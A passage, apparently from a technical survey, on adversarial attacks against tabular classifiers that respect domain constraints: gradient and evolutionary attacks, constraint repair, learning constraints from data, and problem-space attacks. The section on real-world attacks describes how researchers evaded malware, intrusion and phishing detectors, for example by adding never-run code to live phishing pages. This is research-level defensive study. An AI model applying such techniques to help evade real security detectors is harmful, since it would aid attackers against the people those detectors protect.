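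More rules make both problems worse. The botnet data have 360 relational constraints, 326 linear and 34 non-linear by the 2021 paper's count. Each penalty has its own gradient, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's failure to gradients that point in different or even opposite directions. Doubling the number of steps to 2,000 made no difference.

### Evolutionary search

MOEVA, the second attack in the 2021 paper, needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered rows and scores each one on the probability the model gives to the correct class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. A row succeeds if the probability is below the model's threshold, the distance is at most ε, and the penalty is zero.

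The population starts as identical copies of the original row, which is valid. In each round, the program picks pairs of parent rows and creates new rows that take some columns from each. It then randomly changes the mutable columns, within their ranges, and selects the rows that survive to the next round.

The selection doesn't combine the three measures into one score. It favours rows that no other row beats, where one row beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the population contains these rows and the model flags anything above 0.5 as malicious:

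| Row | Probability of "malicious" | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Row B beats C on all three measures, so C is likely to drop out. Neither A nor B beats the other, so both stay. The model misclassifies A, but A breaks a rule, while B is valid but classified correctly. A later row may combine the columns that make A effective with those that keep B valid. CPGD can't combine rows this way because it follows a single row and a single score. A random change can also take a loan from 36 to 60 months in one step, without passing through the invalid terms between them.

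In the 2021 tests, MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the loans and all the botnet examples. It also works on random forests, where gradients are useless because the output stays constant within each box of feature values. There it succeeded on 41.5% of loans, 39.3% of malware files, 31.9% of phishing addresses and 5.4% of botnet examples.

MOEVA's drawback is that it needs a long search. On the botnet network, its success rate was 12.9% after 100 rounds, 99.5% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. A tester who stopped after 100 rounds would have concluded that the network resisted most attacks.

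### Combining the two searches

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues rebuilt the gradient attack as CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent). It runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within distance ε, to reduce the risk of immediately getting stuck among invalid rows. The step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress slows, for example when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised L. Each step continues partly in the direction of the previous one, and CAPGD applies the improved repair after every step.

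These changes reduce the risk of a trap but don't remove it. As printed, CAPGD returns the row with the highest L, even if that row is invalid and an earlier row was a valid success.

Their full attack, CAA (constrained adaptive attack), runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. It accepts an altered row only if the row satisfies the rules, lies within the distance limit and makes the model predict wrongly. The two methods complement each other. In a comparison of CAPGD, MOEVA and a third attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 of the original rows, and only MOEVA succeeded on another 953.

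The combination also saves time. On one credit model, CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeds, running it first adds only a few seconds.

### The 2024 results

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets: phishing addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. For each, they trained five types of neural network designed for tables, and set ε to 0.5. They attacked only correctly classified rows from the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or loans that ended in default.

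They report robust accuracy and count an invalid output as a failed attack. Impossible rows therefore can't lower the score, but a model also scores well if the attack often fails to satisfy the rules. The table shows percentage accuracy on the chosen class before and after CAA.

| Data (relational constraints) | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (14) | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
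| Credit (10) | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| Hospital (30) | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 79.7 → 5.3 |
| Botnet (360) | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |

For the credit model RLN, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Its accuracy stayed at 68.3% under CPGD, which made it look perfectly robust, but fell to 0.2% under CAPGD and 0.0% under CAA.

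Part of this gap probably comes from CPGD's step sizes. CPGD divides its run into about seven stages and cuts the step size to a tenth after each one. In 2021 it ran for 1,000 steps, so each stage had 142. In 2024 every gradient attack except one ran for ten steps, which left one step per stage. The first step was a tenth of ε, the second a hundredth, and so on. If the gradient is scaled to length 1, as is common with L2 distance, all ten steps cover only 0.11ε.

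CAPGD's success doesn't depend on any single improvement. On the credit data, removing one component at a time left RLN's accuracy under attack at 5.3% or less. The repair step mattered only for the credit data, where some rules are equations. Without it, TabNet's accuracy was 30.4% instead of 6.3%.

On the botnet data, none of the gradient attacks succeeded on any of the five models. The evolutionary search cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0.0% but had no effect on TabTransformer or STG. RLN also seemed safe, at 94.0%. But with 200 search rounds instead of 100, the accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it reached zero. TabTransformer and STG still withstood the attack. There may be no valid change that fools these two models, or the search may still be too weak, and the failed attacks don't show which explanation is right.

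Tests with different distance limits on the credit data give clear evidence that the search missed attacks. Simonetto and colleagues report that STG's accuracy under CAA was 38.5% with ε = 1 but 48.9% with ε = 5. Every altered row within distance 1 is also within distance 5, so the true worst-case accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. At least ten percentage points of the second figure therefore reflect attacks that the search missed. The 2024 paper warns that inconsistencies between range limits and relational constraints can produce invalid rows when ε is large.

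The choice of ε also limits which changes the test covers. If every column runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 formulation, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets one column move by half its range, or 25 columns by a tenth each. A 0/1 column can't flip, because that is a distance of 1, and a one-hot category can't switch, because that changes two columns, for a distance of 1.41, so an attack under this limit would never change a tenant into a homeowner. Itzhakev and colleagues object to L2 distance on tables more generally, because it is meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a scale.

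Later researchers have adopted both attacks as tests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), for example, uses CAPGD and CAA to test large pretrained models for tabular data.

### Training against the attacks

Adversarial training adds altered rows with their correct labels to training, so that the model learns to resist them. Simonetto and colleagues retrained all 20 models on examples from PGD and attacked them again with CAA. The results for the credit models cover the full range of outcomes, and are again given in per cent for the attacked class only.

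| Credit model | Accuracy without attack, before → after training | Accuracy under CAA, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |

TabTransformer and RLN became far more robust with no visible downside. VIME barely improved, and STG and TabNet lost most or all of their ability to recognise bad loans.

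On the phishing data, every model improved, reaching robust accuracies between 56.2% and 91.8%. On the hospital data, VIME gained only 1.8 points and STG got worse. VIME's robust accuracy on the botnet data rose from 40.8% to 94.0%, but that test used the standard 100 rounds of search, which had proved too few for the original model.

These figures cover only one class, so they don't count false alarms. After training, TabNet recognised 99.5% of phishing addresses without an attack and 91.8% under attack, but the gain is convincing only if the model still recognises legitimate addresses.

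In the 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues tested training on valid adversarial examples. Retraining the credit network on MOEVA's examples reduced MOEVA's success rate from 97.5% to 85.2%, while retraining it on CPGD's examples reduced that rate only to 94.9%. Retraining the botnet network on MOEVA's examples cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. These tests were demanding in one respect, because the attack could make changes four times as large as those in the training examples.

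### Adjusting the penalties during the search

CPGD gives every penalty the same fixed weight, which is what lets the search in the account example settle on an impossible row. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* gives each rule its own weight and raises it for as long as the row breaks the rule. If a rule is broken by an amount v, its contribution to the penalty is

λv + ½ρv².

After each step, the program adds ρv to λ. At regular intervals, if the rule is still broken, it also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor, up to a cap.

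Suppose an applicant has 8 open accounts out of 6 in total, so v = 2, and the search starts with λ = 0 and ρ = 1. The pull back towards a valid row is the slope of the penalty, λ + ρv, which is 2. After each step, λ is set to the current pull and ρ doubles, so if the row doesn't change, the pull grows to 6 and then 14. Eventually it outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. The penalties for rules that the row already satisfies don't grow, so they restrict the search less.

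On Lending Club loans, this attack succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for MOEVA with the same number of steps. With more steps and a population ten times as large, MOEVA succeeded more often (69.4% against 56.6%), but each of its steps took about six times as long. On the other four datasets, the larger budget brought the two success rates to within about a percentage point of each other. The comparison doesn't include CAPGD or CAA. This attack also needs rules with usable gradients.

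The paper also looks for a single change that fools a model on many rows at once. Such a change worked on 75.4% of unseen rows in a dataset of traffic from medical devices, but on only 2.9% of the loans. The same change has to satisfy the rules in every row it is added to, which is hard when a rule depends on the row's other values. For instance, the number of open accounts can't be raised by one for anyone whose accounts are all open already.

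### Diffusion-based refinement

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step until the result looks realistic. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) use one to pull altered rows back towards valid ones in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between PGD steps, which alter the row to fool the classifier, and denoising steps, which make the row more realistic.

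After each denoising step, CARDIFF also moves the row a short way in the direction that reduces the total violation fastest. For the credit data, this total is the sum of the squared violations of six relational constraints. A row that breaks one constraint by 3 and another by 1 has a total of 9 + 1 = 10. The denoising model has learned where real rows lie, so it can guide the search past points where following the penalty alone would get stuck. The model works less well when the starting row is far from the real data.

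| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF comes much closer to satisfying the rules than the other attacks, but an average of 1.8 means some rows still break them. The accuracy column probably counts impossible rows as successes, since PGD does not enforce the rules and still scores well. These figures are therefore not comparable with the CAA results. The average of squared violations is also a poor measure of how many rows are valid, because a few very bad rows could account for most of CAPGD's 157.8.

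The method requires smooth constraints. Dogoulis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't enforce discontinuous or rule-based constraints without approximations. These include conditional rules and one-hot groups, which are common in tables.

### Guaranteeing that the output obeys the rules

Other methods never output a row that breaks the written rules. *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (2024) converts four generative models into attacks and adds a repair layer to each that corrects every row before output. For the rule a ≤ t, such a layer can lower a to t whenever a is larger. Once trained, a generative model doesn't need a long search for each row. But a repair that doesn't account for the classifier can undo a successful attack, as the solver did to PGD's results.

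*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) instead presents an algorithm, TCGE, that applies as much of an existing attack's proposed change as the rules allow. If an attack tries to raise an applicant's open accounts from 5 to 9 when the applicant has only 6 accounts in total, TCGE could raise the number to 6 at most. It works with many existing attacks and handles both linear and non-linear rules. In tests in four domains, it was faster and more successful than an attack built specifically for constrained tables. As with a repair layer, the result is guaranteed to satisfy only the rules that the user supplied.

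*T-LARA*, a thesis on security classifiers, replaces the numerical search with agents based on large language models. One agent proposes altered rows that satisfy the constraints, guided by estimates of how much each change would cost an attacker. Like MOEVA, the method needs no gradients, so it can test any type of classifier.

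## The case for learning the constraints from data

The solvers and attacks described so far enforce only the rules someone gives them. Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Denial Constraints* that writing those rules is expensive because it requires someone who knows both the subject and the formal language they are written in. Even a good expert will overlook some rules.

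Supporters of learning argue that the table already contains the rules. If open accounts never exceed total accounts in 100,000 loan files, a program can find this pattern by comparing the columns, without being given a definition of an account. It can also test thousands of relations that no expert would think to write down.

Constraints are difficult to learn from data because a table of real cases contains no examples of impossible ones. A learning program has to infer that a combination is impossible from its absence in the table.

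### Deleting every rule that some row breaks

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learn rules with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express, goes through the observed rows one at a time, and deletes each rule that a row breaks. The remaining rules are the learned constraints.

Each candidate rule is a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and a row satisfies it if at least one alternative is true. In one example, the first column is the protocol (0 for TCP, 1 for UDP) and the second is the service (A for SSH, B for DNS, C for NTP). The data contain four kinds of row: (0,A), (0,B), (1,B) and (1,C).

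A candidate clause names one protocol and one or two services, for example "the protocol is 0, or the service is A or C". There are two protocols and six such sets of services, so the program starts with 12 clauses. The table shows which clauses each row deletes.

| Observed row | Clauses it deletes |
|---|---|
| (0,A) | "protocol 1, or service in …" {B}, {C} and {B,C} |
| (0,B) | "protocol 1, or service in …" {A} and {A,C} |
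| (1,B) | "protocol 0, or service in …" {A}, {C} and {A,C} |
| (1,C) | "protocol 0, or service in …" {B} and {A,B} |

Two clauses survive:

- the protocol is 0, or the service is B or C;
- the protocol is 1, or the service is A or B.

A UDP flow doesn't have protocol 0, so under the surviving clauses its service must be DNS or NTP. Likewise, a TCP flow must use SSH or DNS. The program therefore learned rules that exclude SSH over UDP (1,A) and NTP over TCP (0,C) without needing an example of either.

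With more columns, each clause has one alternative per column. A clause for loans might read "the applicant rents, or the loan runs for 36 months, or there are no late payments". The method keeps this clause unless some observed applicant fails all three conditions. Continuous columns have too many values for this method, so Sheatsley and colleagues first group the values into ranges with a clustering algorithm.

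### From general rules to a copy of the data

Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if every row it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid row. For a verifier that searches only the accepted rows, soundness rules out spurious counterexamples, and completeness ensures that a proof covers every valid input. These definitions are not standard. *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (2024) calls a set of rules sound if it contains no wrong rules, which is closer to Sheatsley and colleagues' completeness, because a wrong rule rejects valid rows.

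The balance between the two depends on k, the maximum number of values a clause can list for one column. In another of their examples, each row has a letter from A to D and a number from 1 to 4, which gives 16 possible rows. The data contain (A,4), (B,4), (C,4) and (D,1).

| k | Rows accepted, out of 16 | Accepted rows that are not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (D,2), (D,3), (D,4) |
| 2 | 5 | (D,4) |
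| 3 | 4 | none |

With k = 1, only one clause survives: "the letter is D, or the number is 4". With k = 3, the program memorises the data. Each clause lists all but one of the values in each column, so exactly one row breaks it. For instance, only (D,4) breaks "the letter is A, B or C, or the number is 1, 2 or 3". The program deletes a clause only if the row that breaks it appears in the data, so it ends up forbidding every row that doesn't appear.

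Sheatsley and colleagues prove that raising k never shrinks the set of rejected rows. At the largest k, the rules are sound if all the data are valid, but complete only if the data include every valid row.

The protocol example gives the right answer because its four rows are all the valid combinations. If the data had contained no DNS over TCP, which is valid but less common than DNS over UDP, the program would have forbidden it. With k = 1, the program would have accepted NTP over TCP, which is invalid, because each of the six one-service clauses fails on at least one observed row and no rule would remain.

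Sheatsley and colleagues use k = 1 in their experiments. They want to know how well constraints protect a model in the worst case, so they choose the rules that restrict an attacker the least.

### Attacks on intrusion and phishing detectors

The researchers tested the method on two public tables. NSL-KDD is a set of network intrusion records that dates back to 1999, and the other table covers 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages. Even with k = 1, the number of candidate clauses is the product of the numbers of values in all the columns, so adding a column with five values makes the list five times as long. To keep the list manageable, they cut the phishing table from 48 columns to 10 and the intrusion table from 41 to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy on the intrusion data from 77% to 70%. The method kept 5,330 of about 10,000 candidates for the intrusion data and 1,995 of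 about 8,400 for the phishing data.

The attack begins with ordinary PGD, which ignores the learned rules. If the altered row breaks a rule, a solver tries to repair it with DPLL, the trial-and-error search behind the SMT solvers described earlier. To keep the repaired row close to the one PGD produced, the researchers let the solver change at most 20% of the columns, or two in these tables. It changes the columns whose current values satisfy the fewest clauses.

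Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the rows produced by projected gradient descent (PGD) broke the learned rules. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the rows broke them on both tables. Repairing the rows restored up to 34 percentage points of the phishing model's accuracy, and Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that constraints make a model more robust.

Part of that gain arises because they count a row as correctly classified if the solver can't repair it. The solver failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, which alone is enough to account for 34 points. In the published results listed in *CaFA*, the attack with learned rules, 60% of PGD's examples satisfied the rules after repair, and the same 60% fooled the model. By those figures, every repaired row was still a successful attack. If so, the restored accuracy depends on the two-column limit as much as on the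 constraints.

The researchers' own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection, which alters only the most influential column at each step, avoided most of the failures. After ten steps, at most 10% of its rows broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The researchers also tried enforcing the rules at every step, but in some cases this confined the attack to small, isolated groups of valid rows around the starting point.

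Some of the learned rules match what experts know, for example that a connection the server rejects carries no data, and that a packet with the same source and destination address and port never gets a reply. The program also learned that connections with handshake errors towards a particular service were spread over many destinations. This pattern came almost entirely from probe attacks, in which someone scans a network for open services. The protocol doesn't prevent an attacker from causing the same errors at a single destination, so this rule describes how past attackers behaved.

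### Denial constraints

Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule as soon as one row breaks it. Database researchers have developed methods that tolerate exceptions, mostly for denial constraints. A denial constraint states that certain conditions never hold together. In the usual form, the conditions compare two rows, x and x′:

for all rows x and x′: not (P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₘ),

where each P compares a value in x with a value in x′ using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. For example, Livshits and colleagues consider the rule that no two people live in the same state if one has a higher income but pays the same tax or less.

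Their table of 15 people contains two exceptions. In Washington, Julia earns $27,000 and pays $1,400, while Jimmy earns $24,000 and pays $1,600. In Illinois, Sarah earns $15,000 more than Tim and pays the same. A program that accepts only exact rules has to add conditions, such as "unless one of them is called Julia or lives in Illinois", until no exceptions remain. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (2020) also warns that exact denial constraints can become very large and fail to generalise when the data is noisy.

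Allowing exceptions requires a way to count them, and the counting method can change which rules are kept. The table compares the income rule with the rule that a zip code never appears in two states. Sarah's Illinois record breaks the zip code rule because it has the same zip code as the records of eight people in Washington.

| Rule | Pairs of rows that break it | Rows to remove before it holds |
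|---|---|---|
| In one state, higher income means higher tax | 2 of 210 (0.95%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| A zip code belongs to one state | 16 of 210 (7.6%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

With a limit of 7%, counting pairs keeps the income rule and drops the zip code rule, while counting rows does the opposite. Neither count measures whether a rule is a true domain constraint. The income rule is only a tendency, because two people with the same income can owe different amounts of tax.

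A rule about pairs of rows can restrict a single altered row if the other row stays fixed. Sam, who lives in Washington, earns $49,000 and pays $6,800. With Sam as x′, the income rule becomes "anyone in Washington who earns more than $49,000 pays more than $6,800". Each denial constraint therefore gives one such rule per training row.

### How CaFA mines and enforces its rules

*CaFA* uses a program called FastADC to find denial constraints, each with a violation rate of up to 1%. These would produce far too many concrete rules for a solver, so the researchers rank the constraints, favouring short ones with few violations and strong support in the data. They choose the ranking weights by inspecting the results. In most experiments they keep the top 5,000 constraints, each with the one training row that suits it best.

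To save time, they also restrict FastADC to comparing values from the same column, so it can't directly express the rule that open accounts do not exceed total accounts, which compares two columns of one row. It can approximate the rule with thresholds, such as "nobody with more than 8 open accounts has fewer than 9 in total". Rules about sums and products are even harder to express. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* proposes a richer language with linear arithmetic, but it still can't express the instalment formula exactly, because the formula multiplies columns.

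The attack has three stages. First, a version of PGD adapted to tables alters the row and stops as soon as the model is wrong. It scales each step to the column's range, rounds whole numbers and keeps exactly one category per one-hot group. No numeric column can move by more than a thirtieth of its range. Second, the program repeats the attack, each time freezing the column that contributed least, so that the final version changes few columns. Third, the solver Z3 repairs any broken rules. The program uses binary search to find the smallest number of columns the solver has to change, up to half of them.

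The table shows how the repair affects three neural networks, as a percentage of test rows. The networks classify phishing pages, clients of the Portuguese bank and people in the American census data.

| Data | Fools the model, before → after repair | Satisfies the rules, before → after | Does both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0 → 63.5 | 49.6 → 93.3 | 47.4 → 58.5 |
| Bank | 78.1 → 44.7 | 16.2 → 66.4 | 16.0 → 27.3 |
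| Census | 87.5 → 65.2 | 20.8 → 61.7 | 20.4 → 32.4 |

As in Simonetto and colleagues' test with PGD and a solver, the repair often undoes the wrong prediction. But here the rows it makes valid outnumber those whose wrong prediction it undoes. With the same mined rules, MOEVA produced rows that were both valid and misclassified for 43.5% of phishing pages, 8.8% of bank clients and 20.5% of people in the census data. The freezing step lowers the joint success rates only slightly. Without it, the rates were 67.0%, 28.4% and 32.5%, but successful attacks changed five to seven columns on average, compared with three or four.

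*CaFA* also ran the attack under Valiant's rules. The attack succeeded on 87.6% of rows in the phishing data, compared with 60% in the original study, and on 87.8% and 83.2% of rows in the other two tables. These rules therefore protect a model much less than Sheatsley and colleagues concluded, which is consistent with CAA's high success rates against many models under expert rules.

### Measuring the quality of learned rules

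Attack results depend on whether the learned rules resemble the true ones. *CaFA* tests this on the bank data. It estimates completeness by measuring how many unaltered test rows the learned rules accept. To estimate soundness, it takes four rules that earlier work derived for the table, changes a value in a real row to break one of them, and counts how often the learned rules reject the result.

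| Learned rules | Real rows accepted | Planted violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, about 51,000 clauses | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, each with 500 training rows | 14.4% | 100.0% |

A hundred denial constraints do about as well as 51,000 clauses. The researchers chose the set of 5,000 constraints because it had the best combined score, but it rejects 11.7% of real clients because the few exceptions to each constraint add up. The chosen set rejects 15.3% of real people in the census data and 4.6% of real pages in the phishing data. Some of the attacks counted as failures in the earlier table may therefore have produced possible rows.

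The test of soundness also has a weakness, because a set of learned rules scores well on it partly by rejecting people who could exist. One of the four reference rules is true by definition, since a client whom the bank has not contacted before has no recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. But another requires administrative staff to have exactly a secondary education, and a third requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. In the bank data, 99.8% of rows satisfy the student rule, but a married student of 40 is a valid input.

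More rules also make attacks look weaker. On the bank data, the attack succeeded on about 78% of rows under a small set of constraints with a low combined score, and on about 30% under a large set with a high score. Some of the extra rules exclude impossible clients and others exclude real ones, so the drop doesn't show how much of the protection would exist in practice.

*CaFA* also reports a small test on real web pages. The researchers took 11 live phishing pages, ran several attacks on their feature values, and tried to edit the pages to match. For one page, the attack required an address with one more character and one fewer digit, and a script containing a mail function. They put the function in a part of the script that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before. The best version of the attack led to about six working pages that fooled the detector. Using mined constraints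 worked no better than simply changing few columns. The mining had found coarse relations, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages are too few to establish whether mining helps, but supporters of learning constraints hope to find those subtler kinds of relations.

### Rare people and wrong records

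A learned rule can be false even if it holds throughout the training data. In the loan example, if every tenant in the training data happens to have closed at least one account, a program may learn this as a rule. A proof over the learned domain then does not cover tenants whose accounts are all open, much as the earlier proof did not cover tenants because its domain had none.

Even large tables often lack some valid combinations of values. If a valid combination occurs once in 10,000 cases, a table of 10,000 rows has a 37% chance of not containing it. Sheatsley and colleagues checked whether rules learned only from the training data held in the test data. In the intrusion table, 401 test rows (1.7%) broke at least one rule, and in the phishing table 14 rows (0.45%) did. They take these low rates as evidence that the rules generalise well.

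However, if the test rows are valid, about 9% of the rules learned from the intrusion training data were false, because using the full data reduced the number of clauses from 5,874 to 5,330. For the phishing data, the count fell by about 7%, from 2,143 to 1,995. False rules do little harm to a model's average performance, because few people or connections break them. But an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails, and a proof over the learned domain doesn't cover valid traffic that the rules wrongly exclude.

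Errors in the data cause the opposite problem for Valiant's algorithm. Suppose clerks enter more open accounts than total accounts in one record in 10,000. A table of 45,000 records then has about a 99% chance of containing at least one such error, so the algorithm will almost certainly delete a true rule. The verifier can then return impossible applicants again.

A method that tolerates exceptions can learn true rules despite typing errors, but it can also learn false rules that exclude a small group of real people. If 0.2% of bank records break the rule that students are young, those records could be mistakes or could belong to older students. The percentage is the same either way, so someone has to look at the records or know that older students exist.

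The true rules can also change. A service may stop supporting a protocol, or a bank may introduce a new type of loan. Sheatsley and colleagues note that new rows delete rules that have become too strict. Restoring a rule that has recently become true is harder, because old rows have already deleted it. They suggest recording which rules each row deleted, so that those rules can be restored when an outdated row is removed. Database researchers are working on the same problem for denial constraints. *EviDC* (2026), for example, is an algorithm for updating a set of constraints without starting again.

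For a proof, a loose set of learned rules is better because it excludes few valid rows. The 100 denial constraints accept 99.1% of real clients, and an expert can read them all and remove any that exclude people who could exist. Nobody can do that with 51,000 clauses of 11 alternatives each, and so many "or" conditions would also give a verifier an enormous number of cases to search. If the proof fails on an impossible row, the expert can look for a mined rule that excludes it and check that rule before adding it. Mining saves the expert from having to think of the rules, but the expert still has to judge which ones are true.

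### Density models as input domains

Some researchers learn how typical each input is instead of learning separate rules. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second neural network inside the specification, for example to recognise inputs that resemble the data, because counterexamples that don't are of little use. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a flow model, a reversible network that turns points from a simple distribution into realistic inputs. They design it so that the most typical inputs correspond to a simple region with flat sides, which an existing verifier can search while it analyses the flow model and the classifier as one network. The counterexamples for a digit classifier looked like digits with the flow model and like random noise without it. Both papers test their methods on images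 of handwritten digits, and Xie and colleagues also use traffic signs. On tabular data, a flow model would produce fractional values in one-hot columns, because it is continuous, unless the user added whole-number conditions. It also measures how common an input is, so limiting the domain to typical inputs would exclude applicants who are rare but valid. In the digit experiments, the domain was the most typical 1% of the distribution, so a proof over the same share of loan applicants would leave out the other 99%.

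## The case for judging inputs by real-world feasibility and cost

A row can satisfy every written and learned rule and still be useless to anyone who wants to fool the model. Suppose a credit model rejects an applicant but would approve an otherwise identical one who had a university degree instead of a school certificate. Both rows describe people who could exist. But the applicant can't earn a degree before the application is due, and a fraudster would pay for a forged one only if the loan were worth more than the forgery cost. On this view, a counterexample matters only if some real object could produce the row and someone is able and willing to make the change.

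### From a row back to a real object

Software computes each row from an object such as a loan file, a program or network traffic. An attacker who has found a row that fools the model must then produce an object with those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that this is hard because the mapping φ from objects to rows usually has no inverse. Many objects can share a row, and some rows correspond to no object.

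Suppose a traffic table records the number of packets in a flow, their mean size and the size of the largest. The row (3, 100, 160) could describe several flows. The packets total 300 bytes, so the two smaller ones share 140 bytes, for example as 40 and 100 or as 70 and 70. The row (2, 45, 100) is impossible, because the two packets total 90 bytes but the largest is 100 bytes. Each value is still within a reasonable range, and the maximum is above the mean, as the usual rule requires.

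An expert could write a rule for this case, but nobody can write formulas for everything that makes a computer program work. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack on the object itself. The attacker applies a sequence of edits T to an object z, and the model reads φ(T(z)). The edits have to meet four conditions:

- The attacker can actually make them. A malware author may have a tool that adds code to a program but none that safely removes it.
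- They preserve what the attacker needs. Altered malware must still do its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same way, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judgement to confirm.
- The result survives ordinary preprocessing, such as software that deletes unused code. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors added permissions that the app never used, and a simple check can strip those out.

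Edits also have side effects. To add one harmless-looking function call to a program, the attacker has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and these additions change other columns. If x is the original row and δ the planned change, the model reads

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. They can help or harm the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them before making the edit.

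Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real-world object can fool the model only if some row allowed by the feature-level constraints does. The reverse isn't true, because that row may not correspond to any real object. An attack is guaranteed if such a row exists and the attacker can produce every allowed change exactly, as someone editing an image's pixels can. The attacker doesn't need to be able to produce every change, though, because one successful change is enough.

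Attacks can succeed even within real-world limits on feasibility and cost. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that reads a row of 0/1 columns, one for each component an app might contain. Their program copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the altered apps evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features. Each evasive app took a few minutes to generate.

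For network traffic, *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) combines an ordinary attack such as PGD with an SMT solver, which looks for a sequence of packets with the feature values that the attack found. A real sequence may not match all of them, so the program adds features one by one, starting with the one that the attack changed most, and drops any that the solver can't combine with those already chosen. It then runs each resulting sequence through the classifier, because a partial match may no longer be misclassified. Across three classification tasks and four types of model, the median success rate was 35.3%, compared with 19.6% and 10.3% for two earlier methods.

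A verifier can supply the target values instead. In *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) use the specification language Vehicle to define what an attacker can do, such as change only the timing of packets. They pass the verifier's counterexamples to a traffic generator, which builds complete flows to match. Their method outperformed PGD. It also gives anyone reviewing a counterexample a traffic recording to examine instead of a list of numbers.

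### Who can change which column

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counts a feature as immutable if it can't change by nature or if changing it is infeasible or too costly for the adversary. The second half of this definition depends on who the adversary is. A solver only needs to hold an immutable column at its original value, but the user has to decide whose abilities the query describes. For a loan file, the answer might look like this:

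| Column | Honest applicant | Fraudster | Data-entry error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | cannot change it | can forge a document | can produce any number |
| Income | can earn more, given time | can forge a payslip | can add or drop a digit |
| Hour of application | can choose it | can choose it | can arise from a wrong clock |
| Interest rate | cannot change it | cannot change it | can produce any number |

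A proof that assumes age is fixed covers an honest applicant, but not one who lies about their age or whose age is entered incorrectly. Data-entry errors can break relations between columns, so a query about them should allow any combination of values within the feature ranges. But nobody chooses these errors to fool the model, so the worst-case combination may be very unlikely.

In network traffic, the changes an attacker can make depend on which device the attacker controls. Jin and Apostolaki model two attackers. One controls a computer at the end of the connection and can delay packets, inject up to 20 new ones and pad up to 20% of the existing ones with dummy data. The other controls a router along the route and can only delay packets in one direction. Neither may add more than 20% to the flow's duration, because long delays would make a video call useless.

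### Replacing distance with cost

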